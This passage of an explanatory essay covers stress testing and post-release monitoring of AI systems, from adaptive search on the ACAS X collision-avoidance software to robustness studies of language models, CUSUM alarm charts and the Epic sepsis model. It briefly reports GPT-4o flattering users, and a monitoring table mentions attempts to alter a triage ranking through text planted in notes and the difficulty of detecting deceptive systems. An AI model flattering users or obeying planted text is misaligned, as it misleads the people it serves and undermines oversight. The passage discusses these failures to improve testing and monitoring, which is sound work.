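Neither kind of search can show that a system has no failures, because a search that finds none may have missed some. Formal verification can rule out failures within a mathematical model of the system, but it becomes impractical for large and complex systems.

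Scenario discovery, the method RAND used on water plans, describes the region of futures where failures cluster. A directed search looks for individual failures and can find ones that a sample of thousands of scenarios would miss, but it gives little information about how large the dangerous region is.

### How adaptive stress testing works

In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning algorithm acts as an adversary to the system under test. It chooses disturbances in the environment and learns over repeated trials which ones cause failures.

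Each run begins from a fixed situation, such as two aircraft on converging courses. At every time step, the algorithm chooses a disturbance, the system reacts, and the simulator advances to the next step. The simulator also outputs how probable the disturbance was and whether a failure has occurred. The run ends at a failure or a time limit. The algorithm then updates its estimates of which disturbances are worth choosing and starts another run.

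Its reward has three parts:

- For each disturbance along the way, it receives log p(x | s), where p(x | s) measures how probable disturbance x is in the current situation s.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without a failure, it receives −d, where d is the *miss distance*, such as the gap between two aircraft at their closest point.

The score uses logarithms because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A run whose disturbances have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 has an overall probability of 0.025, so it scores higher than a run with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, whose overall probability is about 0.008, even though two of the second run's three disturbances are more likely.

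The miss distance lets the algorithm learn before it has found any failure. Without it, a run in which two aircraft pass 600 feet apart would look no better than one in which they pass five miles apart. Lee and colleagues set the bonus high enough that the algorithm first searches for a failure and only then for a more probable way of reaching one. A graze and a head-on crash get the same bonus, so the result is the most likely failure, which may not be the worst.

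For the aircraft tests, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used in programs that play Go. The method builds a tree of the sequences it has tried. It mostly continues from moves that have led to high rewards, but gives extra weight to rarely tried moves so that it keeps exploring after an early success. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it completes the run with random disturbances and uses the result to update its reward estimates for the moves that led there.

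The algorithm works without access to the system's internal state. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave the researchers its software as a compiled program that hid this state. They controlled only the seeds, the numbers that set the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same run, so the algorithm could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds. An outside tester can therefore use the method without a company's source code, if the company supplies a working copy of the software and someone has a simulator to run it in.

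In the crosswalk example, Koren and colleagues also trained a neural network to choose disturbances based on the positions and speeds of the car and pedestrians. The collisions it found were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and it needed fewer calls to the simulator.

### The tests of ACAS X

Large passenger and cargo aircraft in many countries must carry a collision avoidance system. It tracks nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. The existing system, TCAS, had a very good record but would have produced many more needless alerts as air traffic grew. The FAA developed ACAS X to replace it, and Lee and colleagues stress-tested the prototypes. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

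They took the starting positions for two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US airspace, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar records. They favoured realistic positions that were likely to lead to a near-collision. The same model supplied the probability of each manoeuvre a pilot might make. Simulated pilots obeyed every instruction perfectly, five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The sensors made no random errors. The only disturbances were therefore the pilots' own manoeuvres. Each encounter lasted up to 50 seconds.

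With 2,000 iterations of the search per encounter, the algorithm found a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations, it found one in 25 of 100. The researchers then compared tree search with random sampling from the same two-aircraft model, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more near-collisions with more time. Random sampling found none at any time limit they tried.

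The 18% is the search's success rate, not a measure of how dangerous it is to fly. The researchers chose risky starting positions, and the algorithm then made the pilots' manoeuvres as unhelpful as it could. By comparison, in ordinary simulations of about 75 million encounters, near-collisions occurred in 0.036% of cases with a later version of ACAS X and 0.044% with TCAS.

Most of the near-collisions had several causes. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the software issued an instruction to climb to the first pilot but before the pilot began to respond, so the pilot started the climb from below the other aircraft. The aircraft were also turning towards each other, which shortened the time available. The software later changed its instruction, but the change came too late because of the pilots' delay. Other near-collisions depended on behaviour that real pilots rarely show,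 such as manoeuvring hard against an instruction before obeying it.

The three-aircraft tests exposed a fault in the design. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. With three aircraft, each could receive conflicting messages from the other two, and the software could then give all three the same climb rate, so they would keep closing in without gaining any vertical separation. The algorithm rated this path as far more probable than one in which an aircraft was trapped between two others, with a probability density of about 6 × 10⁻⁷ compared with about 10⁻¹⁶. These densities rank the paths but are not the chance of an accident. The ACAS X developers already knew about the fault, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it. Still, it is encouraging that the search found it without being directed to it.

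Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other did not. They ran two simulators from the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and rewarded the algorithm when ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near-collision with ACAS X, and these came from ten encounters. When they swapped the systems, they found 39 paths with a near-collision with TCAS, from 22 encounters. These results favour ACAS X, as the ordinary simulations did, but the search also revealed a weakness in the new system. ACAS X tends to alert later, which spares pilots needless alarms but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

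A comparison like this suits any developer replacing a system already in use. OpenAI's A/B test of the new version of GPT-4o compared only averages. A differential search would have looked for conversations where the new version did badly and the old one did well, but it would have missed any sycophancy the two versions shared.

In September 2018, the aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard, partly because of these results. Near-collisions were still possible. Earlier alerts would prevent some of them but would also interrupt many more safe flights, so the designers had to judge how likely each kind of encounter was.

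### What errors in the simulator do

A simulator can omit conditions that cause failures. The ACAS X tests used noiseless sensors and pilots who always followed instructions, so even with more computing time they could not have found a near-collision caused by a random sensor error or by a pilot who ignored an instruction.

A simulator can also exaggerate a danger. In some of the near-collisions, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely. Real cockpits give pilots traffic warnings before any instruction, which makes such blunders less likely, but the simulator did not include these warnings. Lee and colleagues concluded that the manoeuvres were even rarer than their model predicted. In another case, they could not tell how the aircraft would have got into their starting positions.

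Wrong probabilities are harder to notice, because every failure on the list may be real even if the order is wrong. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians' accelerations and sensor errors both follow bell curves centred on zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car hits a pedestrian if either the pedestrian's acceleration reaches three standard deviations or the sensor error reaches two. On a bell curve, the log probability falls by half the square of the number of standard deviations, so it falls by 4.5 for the pedestrian and 2 for the sensor. The sensor error is about 12 times as likely, and the search reports it. If the real sensor is twice as accurate as the simulated one, the same error is four standard deviations, and its log probability falls by 8. The pedestrian's acceleration is then about 33 times as likely as the sensor error, so an engineer who trusted the search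 would have improved the sensor when the pedestrian's acceleration was the more likely cause of a collision.

Directed searches are more prone to these errors than random trials. An algorithm rewarded for finding failures will exploit any simulator flaw that produces them, whereas random trials may rarely trigger it. Engineers can deal with false failures by replaying them and asking pilots or drivers whether they could happen, though this takes time. Missed failures are worse because engineers have nothing to replay. How far simulated behaviour carries over to real use is a separate dispute, and language models make it harder to settle.

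### Testing language models in pairs

Adaptive stress testing needs to know how probable each event is and whether the result is a failure, and both are hard to determine for a language model. Radar records give the probability that an aircraft will turn or climb, but the probability that a user will type a particular sentence is much harder to estimate. A computer can measure the distance between two aircraft, but a lot of advice has no agreed right answer to check a reply against.

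Comparing two replies gets around the second problem. In *metamorphic testing*, which software engineers introduced in 1998, the tester specifies how two outputs should relate without needing to know the correct output for either. In the triage example, the hospital could give the tool the same patient twice with the facts in a different order, and the patient's rank should stay the same. If it then replaced "chest ache for two days after lifting boxes" with "crushing chest pain for twenty minutes", the rank should change a lot.

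A hospital needs both tests because a useless tool can pass one of them. A tool that gives every patient the same rank is stable when irrelevant details change. Random ranks will often change when relevant details do, but they change just as much when irrelevant ones do. Deciding which details are relevant can also take expert knowledge. For example, a patient's age matters for chest pain but may not for a cut finger.

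Most of the 2026 studies described here test whether decisions stay the same when they should, and there is much less evidence on whether they change when they should.

### The same odds in different words

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give the same advice when the same odds are worded differently, such as a 60% chance that a treatment works and a 40% chance that it does not. The study used 240 fictional decisions about health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each decision was presented with four probabilities of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and in three wordings, which stressed the chance of success, stressed the chance of failure, or were neutral. Seven models received the resulting 2,880 prompts and had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

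Switching between the success and failure wordings changed the recommendation in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons, or 32.4%. Only 42 of these changes (0.63% of all comparisons) were reversals between "yes" and "no", and the rest moved into or out of "uncertain". A test that counted only reversals would have made the models look almost perfectly stable.

When the advice changed, the failure wording nearly always made it more cautious. In 1,301 cases, a model's answer went from uncertain to no when the prompt gave the chance of failure instead of the chance of success, and in another 681 it went from yes to uncertain. Together these make up 92% of all the changes. Someone who describes their prospects negatively will therefore tend to get more cautious advice for the same odds.

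To separate the effect of framing from ordinary variation, the researchers rewrote 32 of the scenarios in conversational language and asked three of the models each question three times. Answers to identical wording disagreed in 7% of comparisons, while answers to the two framings disagreed in 34%. Stating both probabilities in the prompt ("60% chance of success and 40% chance of failure") reduced the changes to 6.7%, about the level of ordinary variation. Telling the models to look past the framing reduced them only to 22.8%. A company building an advice tool could include both probabilities in its prompts without retraining the model.

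The recommendation changed in 63% of comparisons for the small and fairly old GPT-4o-mini, 33% for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The overall figure for the seven models was 32.4%, but this may not apply to the strongest models at the end of 2026, none of which were tested. Nor was every change necessarily a mistake. Someone who mentions only the chance of failure may be worried about it, and an adviser could reasonably take that into account. Zhang and colleagues accept that some variation can be justified when a prompt leaves the user's preferences unclear.

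### Agents with faulty information

An agent that carries out a task over many steps depends on more than the wording of one question. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) disturbs four kinds of information that agents rely on: the user's request, the procedures for the task, the context from earlier work, and the descriptions of the available tools. For each kind, it removes something necessary, adds something irrelevant or makes something incorrect, which gives 12 families of disturbance.

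They applied these disturbances to 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and to 25 from Toolathlon, which tests work across several software applications. Each of ten models attempted every task once in its original form and once with a disturbance from each family. A language model wrote the disturbances, and another checked that each one changed only one kind of information and left the task solvable.

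Every model did worse. The average score fell 21.8% on APEX-Agents, from 70.3 to 55.0, and 26.4% on Toolathlon, from 25.0 to 18.4. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, disturbed | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
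| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best score on the original APEX-Agents tasks but lost almost half of it, the largest relative loss of any model on that benchmark. A company that chose a model by its ordinary benchmark score would have picked it. More capable models tended to lose less, but the link was weak and not statistically significant with only ten models. The models' ranking on one benchmark was also a poor predictor of their ranking on the other, so a company would have to test robustness on the kind of work it wants done.

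The cases with missing information come closest to testing whether behaviour changes when it should. In one, the agent had to value a corporate acquisition, but its notes no longer contained a figure the calculation needed. The correct answer hadn't changed, but the agent now needed to ask the user for the figure. Among the five models with detailed results on both benchmarks, missing information in the user's request hurt performance on Toolathlon far more than any other disturbance, while on APEX-Agents, incorrect procedures hurt performance slightly more than several other disturbances.

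Small faults could do more harm than large ones. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool reduced the success rate by 21 percentage points, while adding a tool that did not exist or removing a real one reduced it by only four or five points. Each figure comes from about 20 cases. Xu and colleagues plausibly suggest that a large inconsistency is easy to notice and work around, while a tool with a false description still runs without an error message.

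The researchers also read 30 failed attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 13 tasks that it had completed in their original form. In 27 of them, the agent's written reasoning showed no sign of a problem. In 13 attempts, the first error was accepting a corrupted value and using it in the result. The reasoning never mentioned that somebody might have altered the agent's information. Other models might do better, since the researchers chose this one for its large losses.

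The averages are more reliable than the results for individual models. Each model attempted each original task only once, so one lucky success among the 25 Toolathlon tasks raises a model's original score by four points and makes its later drop look bigger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the ten models tested, also selected which information to disturb. This might have made the test easier for it, although its drop on Toolathlon was close to the average.

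### Rewording science problems

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, gave seven models with downloadable weights 19 problems in subjects such as physics, economics and statistics. Each problem came in eight versions. Besides the original, there was a paraphrase, a version with the facts in a different order, a longer one, a shorter one, one that presented the problem as an academic exercise, one set in a business, and one that added a contrast with a different situation.

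The researchers converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar it was to a reference solution. They counted an answer as stable if rewording the problem changed this similarity by less than 0.05. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most stable model, with 79.6% of its answers counted as stable, while gpt-oss-20b was the least stable at 27.0%.

de Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are more fragile. Their own figures support this clearly for only one of the three families in which they tested two sizes. The larger Qwen3 model was less stable than the smaller one, at 69.7%. But the larger gpt-oss model was far more stable than its smaller sibling, at 64.5%. The larger Hermes model gave stable answers more often (67.1% against 50.7%), although its scores changed more on average. A safer reading is that size does not tell a buyer much about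 stability.

The measure may also score two solutions as almost identical when they differ only in the final number and one is wrong, or score a correct solution in unusual words as a large change. The models answered each version only once, with some randomness in their output, and a limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) may have cut off models that reason at length. With only 19 problems, these effects could matter a good deal.

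All seven models did worse when a problem included a contrast with another situation. The researchers call this universal fragility but acknowledge that adding a contrast does not strictly preserve the problem's meaning. The test resembles a check of whether irrelevant material distracts a model, which is useful but different from checking whether the model gives different answers to the same question.

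### Reliability on easy questions

A model can be inconsistent even on questions that people find trivial. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants.

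The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. For weaker models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time reached 80 percentage points. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

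A small error rate spread across many questions is enough to explain much of the best models' drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97 to the power of 4). This still matters to users, because at that rate an agent that has to read 20 pictures correctly would succeed only 54% of the time. However, the questions are not a random sample of easy ones, so the exam cannot measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

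### What consistency says about correctness

If a question has exactly one correct answer and a model answers two equivalent versions of it differently, at least one of those answers is wrong. So if a model is inconsistent on a share q of the questions, at least q/2 of its answers are wrong, and a tester can know this without knowing any of the correct answers. This bound doesn't quite apply to the framing study, because "no" and "uncertain" can both be reasonable advice about the same risky investment. If it did apply, the study's q of 32.4% would mean that at least 16% of the answers were wrong.

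A consistent model can still be wrong every time. In the tests on science problems, the most stable model had an average similarity to the reference solutions of 0.514, while Hermes-4-70B had the highest, at 0.667, despite being the second least stable. On the disturbed APEX-Agents tasks, Kimi-K3 lost only one point and GPT-5.6-Sol lost five, but GPT-5.6-Sol still scored twice as high. A bank that chose Kimi-K3 for its smaller loss would get much worse work.

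Consistent errors can also be harder to catch. If a hospital runs its triage tool twice on each patient and has a nurse review any disagreement, the nurse will catch some of the inconsistent errors but none of the consistent ones. If the tool always misjudges a certain kind of patient, it will keep doing so until somebody compares its rankings with the patients' outcomes.

Consistency is still worth wanting for its own sake. Two people with the same illness and the same odds should not get different advice because one wrote "survive" and the other wrote "die". That would be unfair to one of them, even if both recommendations were defensible.

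### Failures that the designers left out

A search can find only failures that can occur in its test setup. The ACAS X tests could not find the effects of random sensor errors. *AgentPerturb* introduced one disturbance at a time, so it could not find failures that require two. The framing study used single prompts, which rule out failures that build up over a long conversation.

Defenders of testing can reply that designers supply only the ingredients of a scenario, and the search combines them. Nobody had to imagine an encounter in which two aircraft turn towards each other and cross in altitude during a pilot's delay. Testing can also reveal faults that testers didn't expect, because it runs the real software rather than their idea of it. The fault in three-aircraft coordination came from the FAA's program, so the researchers did not have to build it into their simulator.

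Designers can also let the search control more kinds of disturbance. Koren and colleagues let it control the sensors' errors along with the pedestrians. Each addition makes the search larger and needs its own estimate of how probable the disturbance is. Developers can also ask outsiders, who may think of things their own staff do not. Google released about a fifth of the prompts from *Humanity's First Exam*, and *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announces a public competition to test the reliability of language models.

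These replies work well for missing combinations but less well for missing kinds of failure. To catch GPT-4o's flattery, a search would have needed a requirement about flattery, simulated users who talk to the model for weeks, and a simulation of the feedback loop between their ratings and the model's training. All of this was technically possible in April 2025, but OpenAI would have had to suspect the problem already.

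The objection is therefore a reason to be careful with a clean result, but it does not justify dismissing a failure that a search has found. A clean result means that this search, with these disturbances and this much computing time, found no breach of this requirement. Developers can widen the next search when they learn from real use what they left out, as OpenAI did when it added a sycophancy test, but by then some users have already encountered the failure.

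## Monitoring systems after release

Developers monitor a system after release to find out what their tests missed. The best reason to do this is that some causes of failure don't exist before release. Even with invented users, testers can't test on the habits that millions of people will form around a product, or on the patients who will arrive next winter. Real use also happens on a scale that tests rarely reach, which exposes uncommon failures. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will occur about ten times in a million.

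Anthropic's evaluations have twice missed problems that users noticed in its Claude products. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. Users began reporting problems in early August. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had a similar problem in spring 2026. According to InfoQ (2026), neither internal evaluations nor the staff's own use of the product caught any of three changes that had made it worse, one of which limited how much the model wrote. Fortune (2026) reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the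 company's response to their complaints.

In both cases, user complaints took the place of a monitoring system. They are a poor substitute because they come only from people who notice a fault and are bothered by it, and few GPT-4o users would have complained about flattery they enjoyed.

### What practitioners monitor, and what they find hard

Rao and colleagues' NIST report on monitoring, published in March 2026, is the broadest survey of current practice. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 participants from a larger consortium. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and adding others from their citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop notes by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers, which produced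 six categories of monitoring. For each category, the table gives an invented example based on the hospital triage tool from the earlier sections and a difficulty that the survey found.

| Category | What it measures | Example for a triage tool | Reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of urgent patients ranked too low | Few reliable correct answers to compare with |
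| Operational | Whether the service is steady | Minutes from a patient's arrival to a ranking | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often nurses override the tool | Little research on how users and systems change each other |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Attempts to change a ranking through text in the notes | Detecting a system that behaves deceptively |
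| Compliance | Whether use follows laws and rules | Use on patients outside the approved group | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Longer waits for one group across many hospitals | Harm spread so thinly that no single case shows it |

Some difficulties affected all six categories. Participants had no trusted standards for monitoring methods and did not know where to report incidents. Good monitoring costs money and needs experts who are hard to hire, and competition rewards companies for releasing quickly. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest this could mean researchers have neglected human factors, which seems plausible given how GPT-4o failed. But the survey records what practitioners find difficult, not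 how often monitoring fails, and it includes nothing published after June 2025.

In medicine, many developers do not seem to plan for monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

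### From a log to an alarm

To monitor its triage tool, the hospital first needs to record four things about each decision: the information the tool received, the ranking it gave, what the nurse did, and what happened to the patient. The log should also show which version of the model and its instructions was running. Without the version, engineers can see that errors rose in March but can't connect the rise to an update on 3 March.

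Nobody can review every decision, so the hospital reviews a random sample of 200 a day. This gives an estimate of the error rate for all patients, which complaints can't provide. Pop-up surveys can't either, because people tend to ignore them or answer only when they are unhappy, as one NIST participant warned. The hospital may also want to review more decisions about patients it worries about. If patients over 75 make up a fifth of all patients but half of the reviewed sample, the hospital has to weight their results back to a fifth when it calculates the overall error rate.

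Somebody then has to decide whether each ranking was correct, a step that researchers call labelling. A senior nurse can reread the notes, but this is slow and expensive. Hospital records can show who later needed intensive care, but only after days or weeks. Another AI model can grade thousands of cases overnight, but it may make the same mistakes as the tool, especially if both are built on the same underlying model.

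The hospital also has to choose a statistic to track. The simplest is the error rate. Another is *calibration*, which measures whether events happen as often as the tool predicts. If the tool is calibrated, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to be urgent. The choice of statistic can change the conclusion. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that false positive rates were higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups. Both could cite the same data because they defined fairness differently. A hospital that picks its statistic after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the tool look good.

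Finally, a threshold turns the statistic into an alarm, which has to reach someone with the authority to act on it rather than a shared hospital mailbox. Participants in the NIST workshops said that it is often unclear what to do after a monitor finds an anomaly. The triage tool's adaptive plan specified a response in advance, which was to hide the tool's ranking until each nurse had entered their own.

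### Changes in inputs, in performance and in the right answer

Suppose the triage tool misjudges 3% of patients under 75 and 13% of older ones. If 20% of patients are in the older group, its average error rate is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 13% = 5%. Then a nearby clinic for older people closes, and the older group's share of patients doubles to 40%. The average error rate rises to 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 13% = 7%, although the tool is as good as before on any given patient. This change in inputs is called *covariate shift*.

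Alternatively, the mix of patients stays the same, but under a new medical guideline some younger patients with chest pain should be seen sooner. The tool still follows the old practice, so its error rate for patients under 75 rises to 5.5%, and the average is again 7%. This is *concept drift*, a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Dolin and colleagues distinguish a third kind, *label shift*, in which an outcome becomes more or less common while its typical signs stay the same, as with flu in winter.

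Performance can also fall when neither the patients nor the right answers have changed, as happened with Anthropic's infrastructure bugs. Inputs can also change without reducing performance. If the hospital starts seeing more young people with sprained ankles, its error rate will probably go down. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose testing first whether the data have changed, then whether performance has dropped by more than a set tolerance, and then which patients the drop affects. That order makes sense for explaining a decline, but a hospital that checks performance only after detecting a change in the data could miss a software fault.

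A change in inputs is the easiest of these to see, because the hospital can count its older patients on the day they arrive. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study that tracked such changes in two collections of audio recordings used to detect COVID-19. To see a fall in performance or a change in the right answer, the hospital needs *ground truth*, meaning reliable correct answers, which often arrive late. If it takes 30 days to learn whether a patient's ranking was right, even a chart that needs only eight days of data will not raise an alarm until day 38.

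In some cases, the correct answer is never learned. A patient whom the tool wrongly ranked low may go home and then to a different hospital. A patient whom it ranked high may get prompt treatment and recover, leaving no way to tell whether the case was urgent. For a chatbot that gives personal advice, there may be no record of what the user did next and no agreement on what the right advice was. Without correct answers to check against, a monitor that tracks only inputs can raise an alarm over a harmless change and miss a change in which answer is right.

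### Adding up small deviations

Now suppose the hospital gets its labels promptly. It reviews 200 decisions a day, and at an error rate of 5% it expects 10 errors. The daily count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1. A common rule is to raise an alarm when a day's count is more than three standard deviations above normal, which here means above about 19. If the error rate rises to 7%, the average rises to 14 errors a day, but the count exceeds 19 on only about 7% of days. The hospital would therefore wait two weeks on average for an alarm.

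The *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses instead of judging each day alone. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, give the rule:

- U(today) = the larger of 0 and U(yesterday) + X − μ₀ − K
- Raise an alarm when U is greater than H

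X is today's number of errors, and μ₀ is the normal number. K is an allowance that keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up, set at half of the smallest rise that the hospital wants to catch quickly. H is the alarm threshold. In this example, μ₀ is 10, the smallest such rise is 4, so K is 2, and the hospital sets H at 15. Each day, the running total goes up by the number of errors above 12 (μ₀ + K) or down by the shortfall, but never below zero. The table shows eight invented days at the higher error rate.

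| Day | Errors | Errors minus 12 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | +4 | 5 |
| 3 | 11 | −1 | 4 |
| 4 | 17 | +5 | 9 |
| 5 | 14 | +2 | 11 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| 7 | 15 | +3 | 14 |
| 8 | 16 | +4 | 18 |

No day comes close to the single-day limit, but the sum passes 15 on day eight. At 14 errors a day, the sum grows by an average of 2 a day, so it typically takes about seven and a half days to go from 0 to 15.

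The threshold H determines how often the hospital will investigate false alarms. With H at 15 and the error rate still at 5%, a false alarm should occur only once every few years, compared with about once a year for the single-day limit. Lowering H to 10 would catch the rise about two days sooner but cause false alarms once or twice a year. The chart is also tuned to detect a particular size of change. If the error rate rises only to 6%, the two extra errors a day only offset the allowance, and the alarm takes about a month on average. A sudden jump to 24 errors a day would usually exceed the single-day limit on the first day, while the sum would need a second day to trigger an alarm, so it is sensible to run both.

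*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) uses escalator maintenance records to compare a cumulative chart with one that tests each observation separately. By the 16th observation, the cumulative chart had crossed a threshold set to allow only about one false alarm in 3,000 observations. The other chart raised no alarm, even with a threshold that would allow one false alarm in 50. One set of escalators is weak evidence, but the result is what we would expect mathematically for a small, lasting change.

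Franck and colleagues adapt the CUSUM chart to monitor calibration. Their chart compares an AI model's predicted probabilities with actual outcomes and raises an alarm when the two stop matching. They apply it to a model that estimates whether a picture shows a vehicle or an animal, where new types of vehicle might appear after release. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so a hospital could use it on a vendor's product, but the hospital would need to know the actual outcomes.

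Two practical problems remain. If the nurses who review decisions become stricter, the chart will rise even if the tool has not got worse. A hospital that wants to protect small groups of patients also needs many charts, because an average can hide those groups' problems. If each chart gives a false alarm every four years, 50 charts will give about one a month.

### When most alarms are false

Counting errors in a random sample works for failures that happen in a few percent of cases. For rarer behaviour, developers need an automatic detector that reads everything, which introduces the *base-rate problem*.

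Suppose a chatbot encourages a user's delusion in one conversation in 10,000, and a detector catches 90% of these conversations but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless conversations. Only about 8% of its alarms would be real, because harmless conversations are so much more common. If a company automatically suspended every flagged account, most of the suspensions would be mistaken.

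The detector is still very useful if people review its alarms. At five minutes per conversation, reading the 1,090 it flagged takes about 91 hours, while reading the whole million would take more than 83,000. A second detector can cut the work further. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would keep 81 of the real cases and only one false alarm. But detectors often make mistakes on the same conversations. If the second detector also flagged a fifth of the first one's false alarms, 200 would remain, and only 29% of the final alarms would be real.

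Engineers can also rerun a flagged conversation to see how often the bad reply comes back. If it comes back in six of twenty reruns, they have a fault they can reproduce and try to fix. If it never comes back, it may have been a fluke. Reruns don't help when the detector has wrongly flagged a harmless reply, since it will probably flag similar replies in the reruns too.

Repeated sampling is particularly useful for tracking a rare behaviour over time. If the number of alarms per million conversations rises from 1,090 to 1,180, the behaviour may have doubled, or users may have started writing in a way that confuses the detector slightly more often. Reviewers can distinguish between these explanations by reading a random 200 alarms from each million conversations. Before the rise, they would find about 17 real cases. Afterwards, they would find about 31 if the behaviour had doubled, but only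 about 15 if the extra alarms were all false.

Missed cases are harder to find. In this example the detector misses ten cases per million conversations, and a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations has about a one in ten chance of including any of them. Developers can plant known examples and count how many the detector finds, but this works only to the extent that the planted examples resemble real ones.

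### What privacy leaves visible

This kind of review requires someone to read users' conversations. Anthropic's internal rules limit how and when engineers can see them, particularly when a user has not submitted the conversation as feedback. The company told users that these limits had made the bugs of August 2025 harder to find, because engineers could not examine the interactions they needed to reproduce the bugs.

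Within such limits, developers can still run detectors automatically inside their own systems, read conversations that users choose to report, and ask some users for permission to review a sample. They can also publish totals instead of conversations. Anthropic's tool Clio summarises patterns of use in this way, but Rao and colleagues note that it can't establish what a user intended, and they quote its developers on the trade-off between privacy and detail. Rare failures are the most likely to be missed because of this trade-off. If a tool reported only topics that appeared in at least 1,000 conversations, it would miss a behaviour that occurred in 100 out of a million.

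Privacy also makes it harder for people who hold different parts of the evidence to combine them. The hospital knows what happened to its patients but can't look inside the vendor's model, and the vendor may have no right to see the patients' records. Activity logs can contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and its contracts with business customers may forbid sharing the logs at all.

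### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known case of an outside check on a medical AI system concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes electronic medical records, released a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

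*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of them. The model's AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than one without, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, so only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics.

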